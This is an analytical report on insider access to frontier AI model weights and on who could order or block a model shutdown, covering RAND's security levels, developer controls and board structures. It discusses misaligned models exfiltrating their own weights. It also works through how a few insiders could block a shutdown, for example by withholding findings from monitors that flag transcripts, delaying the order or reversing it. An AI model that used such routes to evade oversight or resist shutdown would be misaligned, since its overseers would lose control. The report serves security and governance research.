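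Several other SL4 measures target senior or well-placed insiders. Hardware prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs. If a senior official is involved in suspected illegitimate access, staff have instructions for reporting it outside the company, for instance to the FBI. People with direct access are subject to a programme like the one the US military uses to check the reliability of personnel who work with nuclear weapons.

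At SL5, nobody may interact with the system without another trusted person present. The weights stay on a completely isolated network unless the developer uses a special protective device. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves the network, including paper documents, and no more than 50 GB may leave per month.

| Example of a shared cap | Time to remove 1,000 GB | Time to remove 100 GB |
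|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 kilobytes an hour from one server | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL4: 5 percent of the weights a year over all connections | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from the isolated network | 20 months | 2 months |

This report's calculations assume a one-terabyte model. The permitted flow increases with the security level, partly because the SL3 cap applies to one way of using the weights, while the SL4 cap covers every connection. RAND said the 5 percent figure needed more research. At SL5 the protection comes mostly from the reviewers. Any storage device that leaves may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, so removing 100 GB would take ten devices, and each would need approval from several people. A group that included or deceived those reviewers could finish in two months.

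The special device, a more radical idea, would hold the weights in tamperproof hardware that can run or fine-tune the model but has no function for releasing the file. RAND modelled it on the devices that guard the most sensitive encryption keys on the internet. It argued that no individual or group could then reach the weights except through a few fixed interactions, so users could not copy them however many worked together. The remaining risk would come from the people who design the device and those who load the weights into it, because a developer might have to train the model elsewhere first. In 2024 RAND knew of no working example.

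RAND also calls for independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If different people ran each layer, stealing the weights from inside might take two, four or eight people, respectively. But RAND doesn't require separate staff, and one administrator with rights over several layers could take the place of several insiders.

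The experts disagreed most about these levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

### The draft standard for SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to get there. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to have the option of SL5 security by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and security researchers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

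*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, came out in March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare. Its acknowledgements name senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though this does not mean they endorse all of it.

The draft puts every job into one of five sensitivity tiers. The top tier is custodians, who are trusted with the weights. Two authorised people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian. Two authorised people must also be present in the protected areas at all times. Only custodians may enter those areas unescorted, and everyone else, including vendors and staff one tier below, must be accompanied by a custodian throughout.

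The smallest group that could knowingly give the required approvals is again two people, as under the loosest reading of SL3. They would still have to get past a hardware limit on outgoing data and a rule that only tested and signed code may run near the weights. The custodian requirement also reduces the number of pairs who could give the approvals. If ten of 50 authorised people are custodians, 445 of the 1,225 possible pairs include at least one custodian (own calculation).

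Thiergart and colleagues set no limit on the number of custodians, and their other rules may increase it. If both people present had to be custodians, a site occupied around the clock would need at least nine of them working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave or illness (own calculation). The protected areas also include any office from which staff can reach the SL5 network, so a company would have to make its researchers custodians or provide each of them with an escort. Making them custodians is much more convenient, but it could expand the top tier from a few dozen people to several hundred, any of whom could give the approval required from a custodian.

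The draft doesn't set a value for the output cap either. It says the limit should make theft infeasible within an acceptable time, but lists the threshold as an open question, so it isn't yet possible to work out how many people the cap would require. Another open question is whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is limited, and see this as a reason to require two people.

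They also treat misaligned models that try to copy themselves out as a separate insider threat. They expect the defences against states to cover much of this danger, and leave measures aimed specifically at such models to later versions. Thiergart had been less optimistic about the long run, saying in 2025 that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely and that strong containment would only provide more time.

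*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden loyalties and backdoors in models, extends RAND's scale beyond theft. It calls for voluntary US standards against tampering. The standards would have three levels, with the upper two matched to SL4 and SL5.

### Secrets that one person can carry out

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), applies the same approach to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It keeps the 2024 levels for weights, adds five parallel levels for these insights, and lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain them.

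Access to insights is much harder to control than access to weights, because a developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, while its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so an output cap measured in gigabytes would not stop them from leaking, and conversations outside work need no approval. One knowledgeable employee is therefore enough to leak an insight, and may not realise it is secret. The participants in this study rated threats from human intelligence as highly feasible for all five grades of attacker, while the 2024 experts had given the two weakest grades little chance of bribing anyone.

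The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means reducing the number of people who know a complete insight. If three teams each know one essential part, a thief needs someone from each (own calculation, assuming that nobody can work out the missing parts). The drawback is that colleagues can't talk freely about their work, and at the upper levels the restrictions extend to researchers' travel.

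A developer may reasonably protect its weights and its insights at different levels, for instance SL4 for the weights and only SL2 for the insights. Very many people could then know how to build a similar model, even if few had access to the weights. For a rival company or state, this know-how might be worth as much as the weights, since between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. For a misaligned model trying to escape, the know-how would be a poor substitute for its weights, because whoever used it would still have to train a new model, which might not share the first one's goals.

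## What AI developers disclose about which staff hold access

RAND's ceilings are recommendations, and a developer could be far above or below them without outsiders knowing. Anthropic has given one clue to its real number. When it explained a change to its safety policy in May 2025, it referred to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", but it didn't give a figure.

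Companies describe their controls, and sometimes what particular teams do. Readers can infer from this roughly which jobs come with which access, but not how many people have it.

### Roles and the access they carry

In the table below, "documented" means a company has described the access, "reported" means journalists have described it, and "inferred" means it follows from what the job normally involves. Not everyone in a listed role necessarily has the access.

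| Role | Weights | Deployment switches | Monitoring systems | Training pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and other training engineers | Inferred: likely, because training jobs read and write them | Inferred: can stop their own runs | Inferred: little | Documented: can change training tasks |
| Inference engineers, who run models for users | Inferred: likely, through the program that loads them | Inferred: yes | Inferred: service logs | Reported: could read much of the code at OpenAI |
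| Reliability engineers, who keep services running | Inferred: possible, through the servers | Inferred: yes | Inferred: service alerts | Reported: could read much of the code at OpenAI |
| Security staff | Inferred: may approve access without having it | Inferred: can cut off accounts and machines | Documented: trace the source of alerts | Documented as a plan: review infrastructure changes |
| Identity and access administrators | Inferred: can grant access | Inferred: can grant access | Inferred: can grant access | Inferred: can grant access |
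| Safety researchers | Inferred: some, for interpretability | Inferred: rarely | Documented: read flagged transcripts | Documented: help improve training tasks |
| Executives | Inferred: rarely, but can ask for it | Documented: authority over deployment | Inferred: see the findings | Documented: authority over development |
| Cloud-provider staff | Inferred: some can reach the servers | Inferred: can cut the power | Inferred: keep the provider's own logs | Inferred: some can reach training servers |
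| Outside evaluators | Documented: none needed, as they send requests | Inferred: none | Documented: one person tested them for three weeks | Inferred: none |
| Data-labelling contractors | Documented: none reached in a 2026 incident | Inferred: none | Inferred: none | Documented: about 50,000 people on feedback platforms |

All the documented examples are about Anthropic. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions employees who are each responsible for some of a model's training tasks, and alignment researchers who help improve those tasks. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a safety researcher who reviewed about 20 transcripts a week that automated monitors had flagged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the figure as about 50 and also mentions an outside tester from the evaluation organisation METR.

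The size of the decisive group depends most on the administrators, but the least public information is available about them. Anthropic hasn't published how many administrators it has, or whether one of them could change the list of approvers alone.

Anyone who can change the software that uses an automated account may be able to use that account's access. A count of employees with their own accounts would also leave these people out. During a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems that contain weights or customer data, but it gave no figures for either kind.

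The number of people with access also depends on whether they hold it permanently or only when they ask for it. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic wanted to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights. Staff would instead get temporary access after giving a reason, using a hardware security device and obtaining another employee's approval. Researchers would get tools that did not expose the weights directly. Under such a system, perhaps nobody would have access on an ordinary day, even if several hundred people could request it.

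### Which of Anthropic's controls bind an insider

In February, Anthropic listed ten notable controls that protect its model weights. Four mainly guard against stolen credentials: hardware security keys, a rule that only approved devices can log in, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, and a block on sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. These four do little to stop an authorised employee, who already has a key and an approved device and works from an approved network location.

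The other controls constrain insiders more directly. A second employee must approve access to weights. Limits on data transfer slow the removal of a multi-terabyte file, and technical rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control. Anthropic also allows only approved software on employees' devices, separates parts of its network and monitors for unusual activity. In the security drive, it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

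The two-person approval rule suggests that anyone stealing through the official route would need a second person, either an accomplice or a colleague who approves the request without suspecting anything. But Anthropic redacted part of its description of this rule in February. The August report listed the same ten controls, with redacted caveats on six of them, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that readers can't tell which six. The redactions could include an exception for administrators or emergencies, which would reduce the number of people needed to one.

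### Basic and sophisticated insiders

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the stricter of two sets of protections Anthropic uses for its models. The company first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders the standard was meant to stop. The policy had previously made an explicit exclusion only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

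An insider is "sophisticated" if they have, or can request, access to systems that process weights, regardless of their skill. A gifted hacker in the sales department is therefore a basic insider. The standard covered thousands of employees who would have to break into those systems, but excluded the much smaller group who already had access or could request it.

Anthropic gave two reasons. First, it saw the main danger at this level as a model helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought this would require many users to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than from theft. The few employees capable of theft therefore made little difference to the risk. Second, for models that can do AI research, Anthropic was mostly worried about a model sabotaging the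 company's work from inside, which does not require anyone to steal weights.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a single thief could publish the weights and give many users a model without safeguards. The second is reasonable for sabotage, but a misaligned model might also copy itself out of the developer's control. Anthropic's own February report includes "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among the eight routes to serious harm it considered.

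Anthropic still distinguishes between sophisticated and unsophisticated insiders in 2026, but the definition is now in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. A complete rewrite of its policy in February removed the detailed lists of required controls. In the version that took effect in July, the two kinds of insider appear only in the history of past changes, and Anthropic promises in the main text to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. In February, Anthropic said its protections covered "unsophisticated insiders" and kept the 2025 definition of sophisticated ones, who remained out of scope then and in August.

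The approval rule and the transfer limits apply to such people too, but Anthropic doesn't claim these measures would stop them from taking the weights. Its recommendation that the whole industry guard against even the most privileged insiders applies only once AI can automate AI research. Anthropic also says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

### Do a cloud provider's staff count?

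Anthropic's models also run on other companies' machines. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and versions for US national security agencies ran on Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret work. Some workers in these companies' data centres can reach servers that hold Claude's weights.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was in breach of its own policy. The policy's ASL-3 standard was supposed to protect model weights from corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that such a team, acting on the orders of a senior executive at a cloud provider, could get practically unlimited physical access to a server, alter the access logs and read the weights from the machine's memory. He did not think Anthropic was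 being especially reckless, but he objected that its security did not match what it had promised.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Clinton couldn't discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton said in a later message that the May 2025 change dealt with the concern.

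Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, likewise thought the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft. Habryka estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and a roughly 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. These are personal guesses, and a provider caught stealing from a partner would lose far more than that partner's business.

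Karnofsky and Habryka also disagreed about what "insider" means. Karnofsky pointed to a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that seemed to include partners' staff. Habryka had asked between five and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and concluded that Karnofsky's reading was unusual.

The choice greatly changes the count. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would be sophisticated insiders on Anthropic's reading, whereas Habryka and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky objected that insiders outside the company would be outnumbered by those inside it, and did not believe that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to weights. Habryka replied that authorisation did not matter, because the policy referred to access to *systems* that process weights. None of these figures comes from a company disclosure, and Habryka did not show the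 calculation behind the larger one.

Karnofsky meant people with authorised access to the weights, so Anthropic would be claiming to stop a technician who has only physical access to the servers. This reading excludes few people from the promise, but it requires Anthropic's protections to work against whoever runs the building that houses the servers. A broader reading, which also excludes people with only physical access, makes the promise easier to keep but may exclude thousands of people.

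Karnofsky offered to press for clearer wording in the next policy, but the February 2026 report repeated the definition based on access to systems and did not mention partners' staff. As Anthropic builds its own data centres, some of the technicians who can reach the servers may be its own employees or contractors rather than partners' staff. Anthropic added the physical security of these data centres to its goals in October 2026.

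### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's current plans for protecting weights are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". By 1 July 2027, it wants to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements. It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

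Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, months before the July deadline. For that stage, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks, which RAND's upper levels rely on heavily, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

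The other large developers' published commitments contain less about staff. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to storage holding weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 measures security by RAND's levels, and recommends stronger security for models that can speed up or automate AI research. Meta came closest to limiting how many staff hold access. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team, and a critical-risk one to a small number of experts. In August 2025, xAI described its security as sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models.

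None of these documents gives a figure for "core team" or "small number". They date from 2024 and 2025, and companies often revise such texts. Anthropic, for example, issued four new versions of its policy between April and July 2026.

xAI's wording doesn't separate outsiders from employees. A disgruntled engineer with access to the weights is a motivated non-state actor, so on a literal reading xAI promised more than Anthropic does. It seems unlikely that xAI was really ahead on insiders. A short, general promise can easily sound stronger than a detailed one that lists its exceptions.

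### Who could see what at OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters cited five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said the company kept most of its code in one shared repository (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some would-be thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

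According to the same people, employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

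OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only some of its code and not the model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. Those actions included finding a recording device in an executive conference room.

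The story is evidence that a great many employees could read valuable know-how, but not that they could read the weights. OpenAI itself says the weights are separate from the code, which is plausible because a file of several terabytes doesn't belong in a code repository. Wide access to code could still help someone plan a theft, because code often shows how systems connect and which accounts they use.

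One source said that in August the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. We can't calculate how many people that was without the total number of production engineers. Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Both moves probably improved security overall, but they may also have increased, at least temporarily, the number of people who know how the controls work or have permission to change them.

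### Contractors and the Mythos Preview incident

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Mythos Preview. They had gained access on the day Anthropic announced that it would release the model to a limited number of companies. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source. According to Fortune (2026), one member's job at a contractor helped the group get in.

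This was probably the incident already described, in which contractors at data-labelling firms got a key for sending requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It said nobody had reached any weights or customer data.

That is the company's account, but it is plausible because the key only allowed them to send requests. The incident shows how few people it took to use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, but it offers little evidence about how many it would take to steal the weights. Anthropic took much longer to notice the problem than to fix it.

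Contractors are probably the largest group with any access. About 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and only the outside vendors had vetted them. For that whole period, as The Next Web also noted, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on their traffic. To use an invented figure, if 100 people at Anthropic could reach the weights, the contractors would outnumber them by 500 to one. Someone who wanted help misusing a model could approach any of the contractors, but stealing the weights would require help from one of the far fewer people who could reach them.

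### What security level have they reached?

Outsiders have tried to place the leading companies on RAND's scale. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, put its fictional leading developer at SL2 in early 2026. Habryka suspected that many attackers without a state's resources could get Claude's weights once the weights were on Microsoft's servers, but had very little confidence in this. Neither had inside access to the defences.

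Anthropic's description of its own limits is better evidence, because the company gains nothing by understating its security. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled insiders, including those who work with the weights, but Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes these people from the threats it covers. Anthropic does have several measures that RAND asks for at SL3, such as approval by a second person and limits on outgoing data. This suggests that its protection against insiders falls somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Its protection against outside criminals may be better.

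In August, Anthropic also stated that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws. The claim is less reliable for its competitors than for itself, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and would find the claim convenient to believe. Still, former OpenAI employees described looser habits there, at least for code and research documents. They may be unrepresentative, because people who were satisfied with security had less reason to talk to a reporter. No public evidence shows that any developer has fully reached SL3.

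### What a proper count would need

A company could truthfully give several different counts of the people with access to its model weights. If 12 employees have permanent access, another 150 can request it and six administrators can grant it, the count could be 12, 162 or 168 (own calculation, with invented figures). Including a cloud provider's technicians would raise it further.

A count that outsiders could use would have to separate these groups, by giving the number of different people who:

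- can read or copy the weights at any time;
- can request that access, and how many received it in the past three months;
- can approve a request, and how many approvals each one needs;
- can change the permissions, the approval rules or the code that loads the weights;
- control an automated account with access;
- work for a partner and can reach the servers, physically or through administrator rights.

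The company would also have to disclose how these groups overlap, so that an auditor could work out the smallest group able to take a copy of the weights by any route. The size of that group would be more informative than the length of any list, and the most useful disclosure would be whether one person could do it alone.

Publishing exact counts of staff with access might help someone trying to recruit an insider, but ranges such as "11 to 25" would reveal little. Anthropic already publishes one such number. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them. Anthropic made the change partly because it was growing and some material was too sensitive to share so widely. At least 200 people should therefore be able to read the caveats about weight security that the public can't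 see. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information, and they could check a count without publishing anyone's name.

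## Who can order, carry out or block a shutdown

Many of the people who can stop a model have no access to its weights. They include engineers who run the service, directors who could replace a chief executive, and officials who could order the company to act. Which of them matter depends on what the company is trying to stop.

### Five kinds of shutdown

Developers publish little about who would handle a shutdown. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), people still make the most consequential go/no-go decisions, particularly chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for a company's scaling policy, and safety committees. The rest of this table is inferred from what each job normally involves.

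| What stops | Who probably decides | Who carries it out | Who could act if they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | A senior executive | Engineers who run the service | Colleagues on the same rota; cloud companies that sell access; a government |
| Internal use | Senior executives and research leaders | Engineers who run internal services; administrators who can cancel accounts | Other administrators; whoever operates the servers |
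| A training run | Research leaders, or an executive for the largest runs | Any engineer who controls the job | Data-centre staff, by cutting the power |
| Every running copy | The chief executive, probably with the board | Staff at every site, including other companies' sites | A government with authority over each site |
| The stored weights (deletion) | The chief executive and the board | Storage administrators at every site | Almost nobody without the same permissions |

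Closing public access to a model is technically simple, but the company has to close every channel. If Anthropic refused to withdraw a model, any of the three cloud companies that sell access to Claude could stop offering that model, but customers could still use it through the other channels.

Ending internal use is a harder decision, because the company's own work may depend on the model. Pistillo and colleagues report that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Fewer people can also raise the alarm when a model is used only internally. According to Delaney and colleagues, Mythos Preview ran inside Anthropic for six weeks before the company announced it, so customers had no chance to notice a problem in that time.

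Halting a training run is less disruptive. Training jobs save their progress at intervals, so a halt loses only the work done since the last save. A single engineer can usually stop or resume a run.

Powering off every running copy takes more than one willing person. Every site has to comply, so a group can block the shutdown by keeping a single site running. If there are ten sites and each independently has a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is only about 60 percent (own calculation, with invented figures). The developer may also be unable to shut down some sites on its own. Anthropic's staff might not be able to switch off the versions of Claude on Amazon's secret and top secret clouds without help from Amazon or the agencies that use them.

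Deletion has the same weakness and is harder to check, because a backup on a disk, unlike a running copy, draws no power and produces no network traffic. One administrator who keeps a backup can defeat the order without anyone noticing. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement. Deletion is usually the least urgent kind of shutdown, though, since stored weights do nothing until someone runs them.

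### Who can overrule Anthropic's chief executive

If a chief executive won't order a shutdown, the board can overrule or replace them. Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026, made to prepare for a public share sale, describes who would choose its board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the two shares that matter most, neither of which gives its holder any claim on profits.

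The first belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic describes the trust's members as financially disinterested. The trust has seats for five trustees, and one was empty in October.

The second share belongs to a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining directors. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. The founders decide by majority how to cast this vote, so any four of the seven control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

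The number of founders needed for a majority can fall as founders leave, because only continuing founders are counted, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The founders' voting share lapses only after there have been fewer than three continuing founders for 90 days. With three left, two of them would control 50.1 percent of the vote (own calculation).

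None of these people can order a shutdown simply by voting their shares. Popular AI notes that the filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can choose directors, the directors can instruct or replace the chief executive, and the chief executive can instruct the engineers. Each step takes time, and somebody can refuse at any of them.

Directors appointed by the trust also fell short of a majority before the filing. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board in April, Anthropic announced that trust appointees now held the majority, but one of them resigned in May. In early October, the pseudonymous forum author loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted six sitting directors, three of them appointed by the trust, and found that the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest.

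If this board voted on whether to order a shutdown, the chief executive and two other directors could block the shutdown with a tied vote, whereas a group without the chief executive would need four directors (own calculation). If the trust filled the empty seat, any blocking group would need four of the seven directors. The vacancy therefore makes it easier for the chief executive to block a shutdown.

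The trust does get advance notice of some actions. loops gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model, and presumes the notice is meant to let the trust intervene through its directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, a long dispute over a shutdown could be decided by the founders and staff, who would have the most to lose if the company's main product went offline.

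### OpenAI's structure, and the dismissal of 2023

At OpenAI, too, a body with a public mission controls a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In June, Fortune (2026) compared the two companies and reported on a paper that concludes Anthropic's arrangement is better but does not resolve the tension between mission and money.

Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove OpenAI's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which had four members in late 2025, can require the company to halt a release. If the committee decides by simple majority, three members can order a halt and two can block it (own calculation).

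OpenAI's committee is the clearest published example of a small group outside management that can keep a model from the public, since Anthropic has not described a committee with this power. But the committee's stated power is to halt releases, and it may not extend to internal use or a training run. The arrangement may also change. One person Fortune interviewed would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

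OpenAI's board had formal control of the company in 2023 but gave in to its staff. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed. The other three could still outvote him on the board, which now had four members, but within five days of the dismissal they agreed to Altman's return, and two of them gave up their seats.

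The case tested the board's power to replace the person whose order a shutdown might require. It tested none of the five kinds of shutdown, because the board did not try to stop a model and ChatGPT kept running throughout. Four people could dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last once about nine in ten employees opposed it.

A board that shut down the company's main product might meet the same resistance. But employees in 2023 had reasons to resist that might not apply in an emergency. The directors had explained very little, and many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the directors had presented evidence that a model was dangerous, they might have kept the support of much of the staff. They would also have needed only a few engineers to carry out a shutdown.

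### Four ways to block, and how long each one works

An insider can block a shutdown by formally vetoing it, withholding the information that would prompt the order, refusing to carry out the order or doing so late, or reversing the shutdown afterwards. One well-placed person can often keep the model running for an hour in any of these ways, but keeping it running for weeks takes more people, because others step in.

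To put numbers on this, imagine a developer with the following arrangements:

- The chief executive must order any shutdown.
- Any of four on-call engineers can carry out the order or undo it.
- One administrator can lock the engineers out.
- One researcher reads the transcripts that automated monitors have flagged.
- A cloud provider runs the servers, and either of its two duty managers can cut the power.
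- The board and trust look like Anthropic's in October, and the trustees decide by simple majority.

| Way of blocking | First hour | After a day or two | After several weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal veto | 1: the chief executive | 3: also two directors | 5: also two trustees |
| Withholding information | 1: the researcher | 1: the researcher | About 2 after a month and 5 after six months |
| Refusing or delaying | 1: the engineer on duty | 3: the administrator and both duty managers | 4: also the managers' boss |
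| Reversing the order | 1: any of the engineers | 3: the administrator and both duty managers | 4: also the managers' boss |

All these figures are own calculations, and they apply only to the imaginary developer.

A formal veto blocks a shutdown only until someone higher up overrules it. Once the board meets, the chief executive needs two directors to tie the vote. The trust could then break the tie by filling the empty seat, so the chief executive also needs two of the four trustees to prevent an appointment. These numbers apply only if everyone waits for an order. An engineer willing to break the rules could take the model offline before the board decides.

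**Withholding information** may be the easiest way to block a shutdown. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If one person reads all 50, they can conceal what they find.

Keeping the problem quiet gets harder as others notice it. Suppose ten colleagues each have a 2 percent chance of noticing it in any week. The chance that none of them has noticed is 45 percent after four weeks and 0.5 percent after 26 weeks, when on average about four of the ten know (own calculation, with invented figures). The researcher would have to win over each of them. If the problem also shows up outside the company, for instance in a customer's records, the number of people to silence could rise much faster.

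**Refusing or delaying** works only until somebody else gets the order. A single engineer might gain an hour by claiming that the controls aren't working. To hold out longer, the group could recruit all four engineers, or just the administrator who can lock them out. The company would then ask the cloud provider to cut the power, so the group would also need both duty managers, and eventually the person who could replace them. Holding out for a day would take three people with the administrator, or six without.

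If no output cap is in force, an overnight delay would be long enough to cover the theft of a two-terabyte model.

**Reversing the order** first requires someone who can restart the model. Colleagues can then stop it again, so to keep it running the group needs the same people it would need to refuse the order. But a reversal may be harder to notice than a refusal, because staff expect services to come back after an outage and some may not know that this one was supposed to stay off.

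The table leaves out governments, which can overrule everyone in it.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government directing it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to both models but kept its other models available.

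Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had cut off all customers by the following afternoon, and Fortune (2026) reported that it did so late on the Friday. A model used by hundreds of millions of people was offline within about a day of the order, and perhaps within seven hours.

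Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it. It understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It also thought governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The government relaxed the order in stages. By 27 June it had partly lifted the ban and was controlling which companies could use the models, as Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. Both models were available again on 1 July, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. The suspension lasted 19 days.

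Of the five kinds of shutdown, this case fully tested only the closing of public access, and only for two models. It also restricted internal use by barring foreign employees from the models, but Anthropic did not say that its American staff had stopped using them. The statement does not mention an interrupted training run, and nobody was told to power off every copy or delete the weights.

Anthropic's leaders chose to comply, so the case didn't test whether insiders could block a shutdown. It does show that a company's executives can disagree with an order and still take the service down within a day. Insiders would have found it difficult to resist the order secretly, because hundreds of millions of users could see whether the models were working. An order to stop internal use would be much easier to resist, because outsiders can't observe that use.

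A government agency that relied on a model could press the developer or cloud provider not to shut it down. Engineers could not easily overrule the agency, however many of them wanted a shutdown.

### What the law and the companies' frameworks require

The legal basis for the June order probably would not support the other kinds of shutdown. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used this power for chip exports to China, but never as broadly as in the June order. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to stopping a training run by American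 staff in an American data centre.

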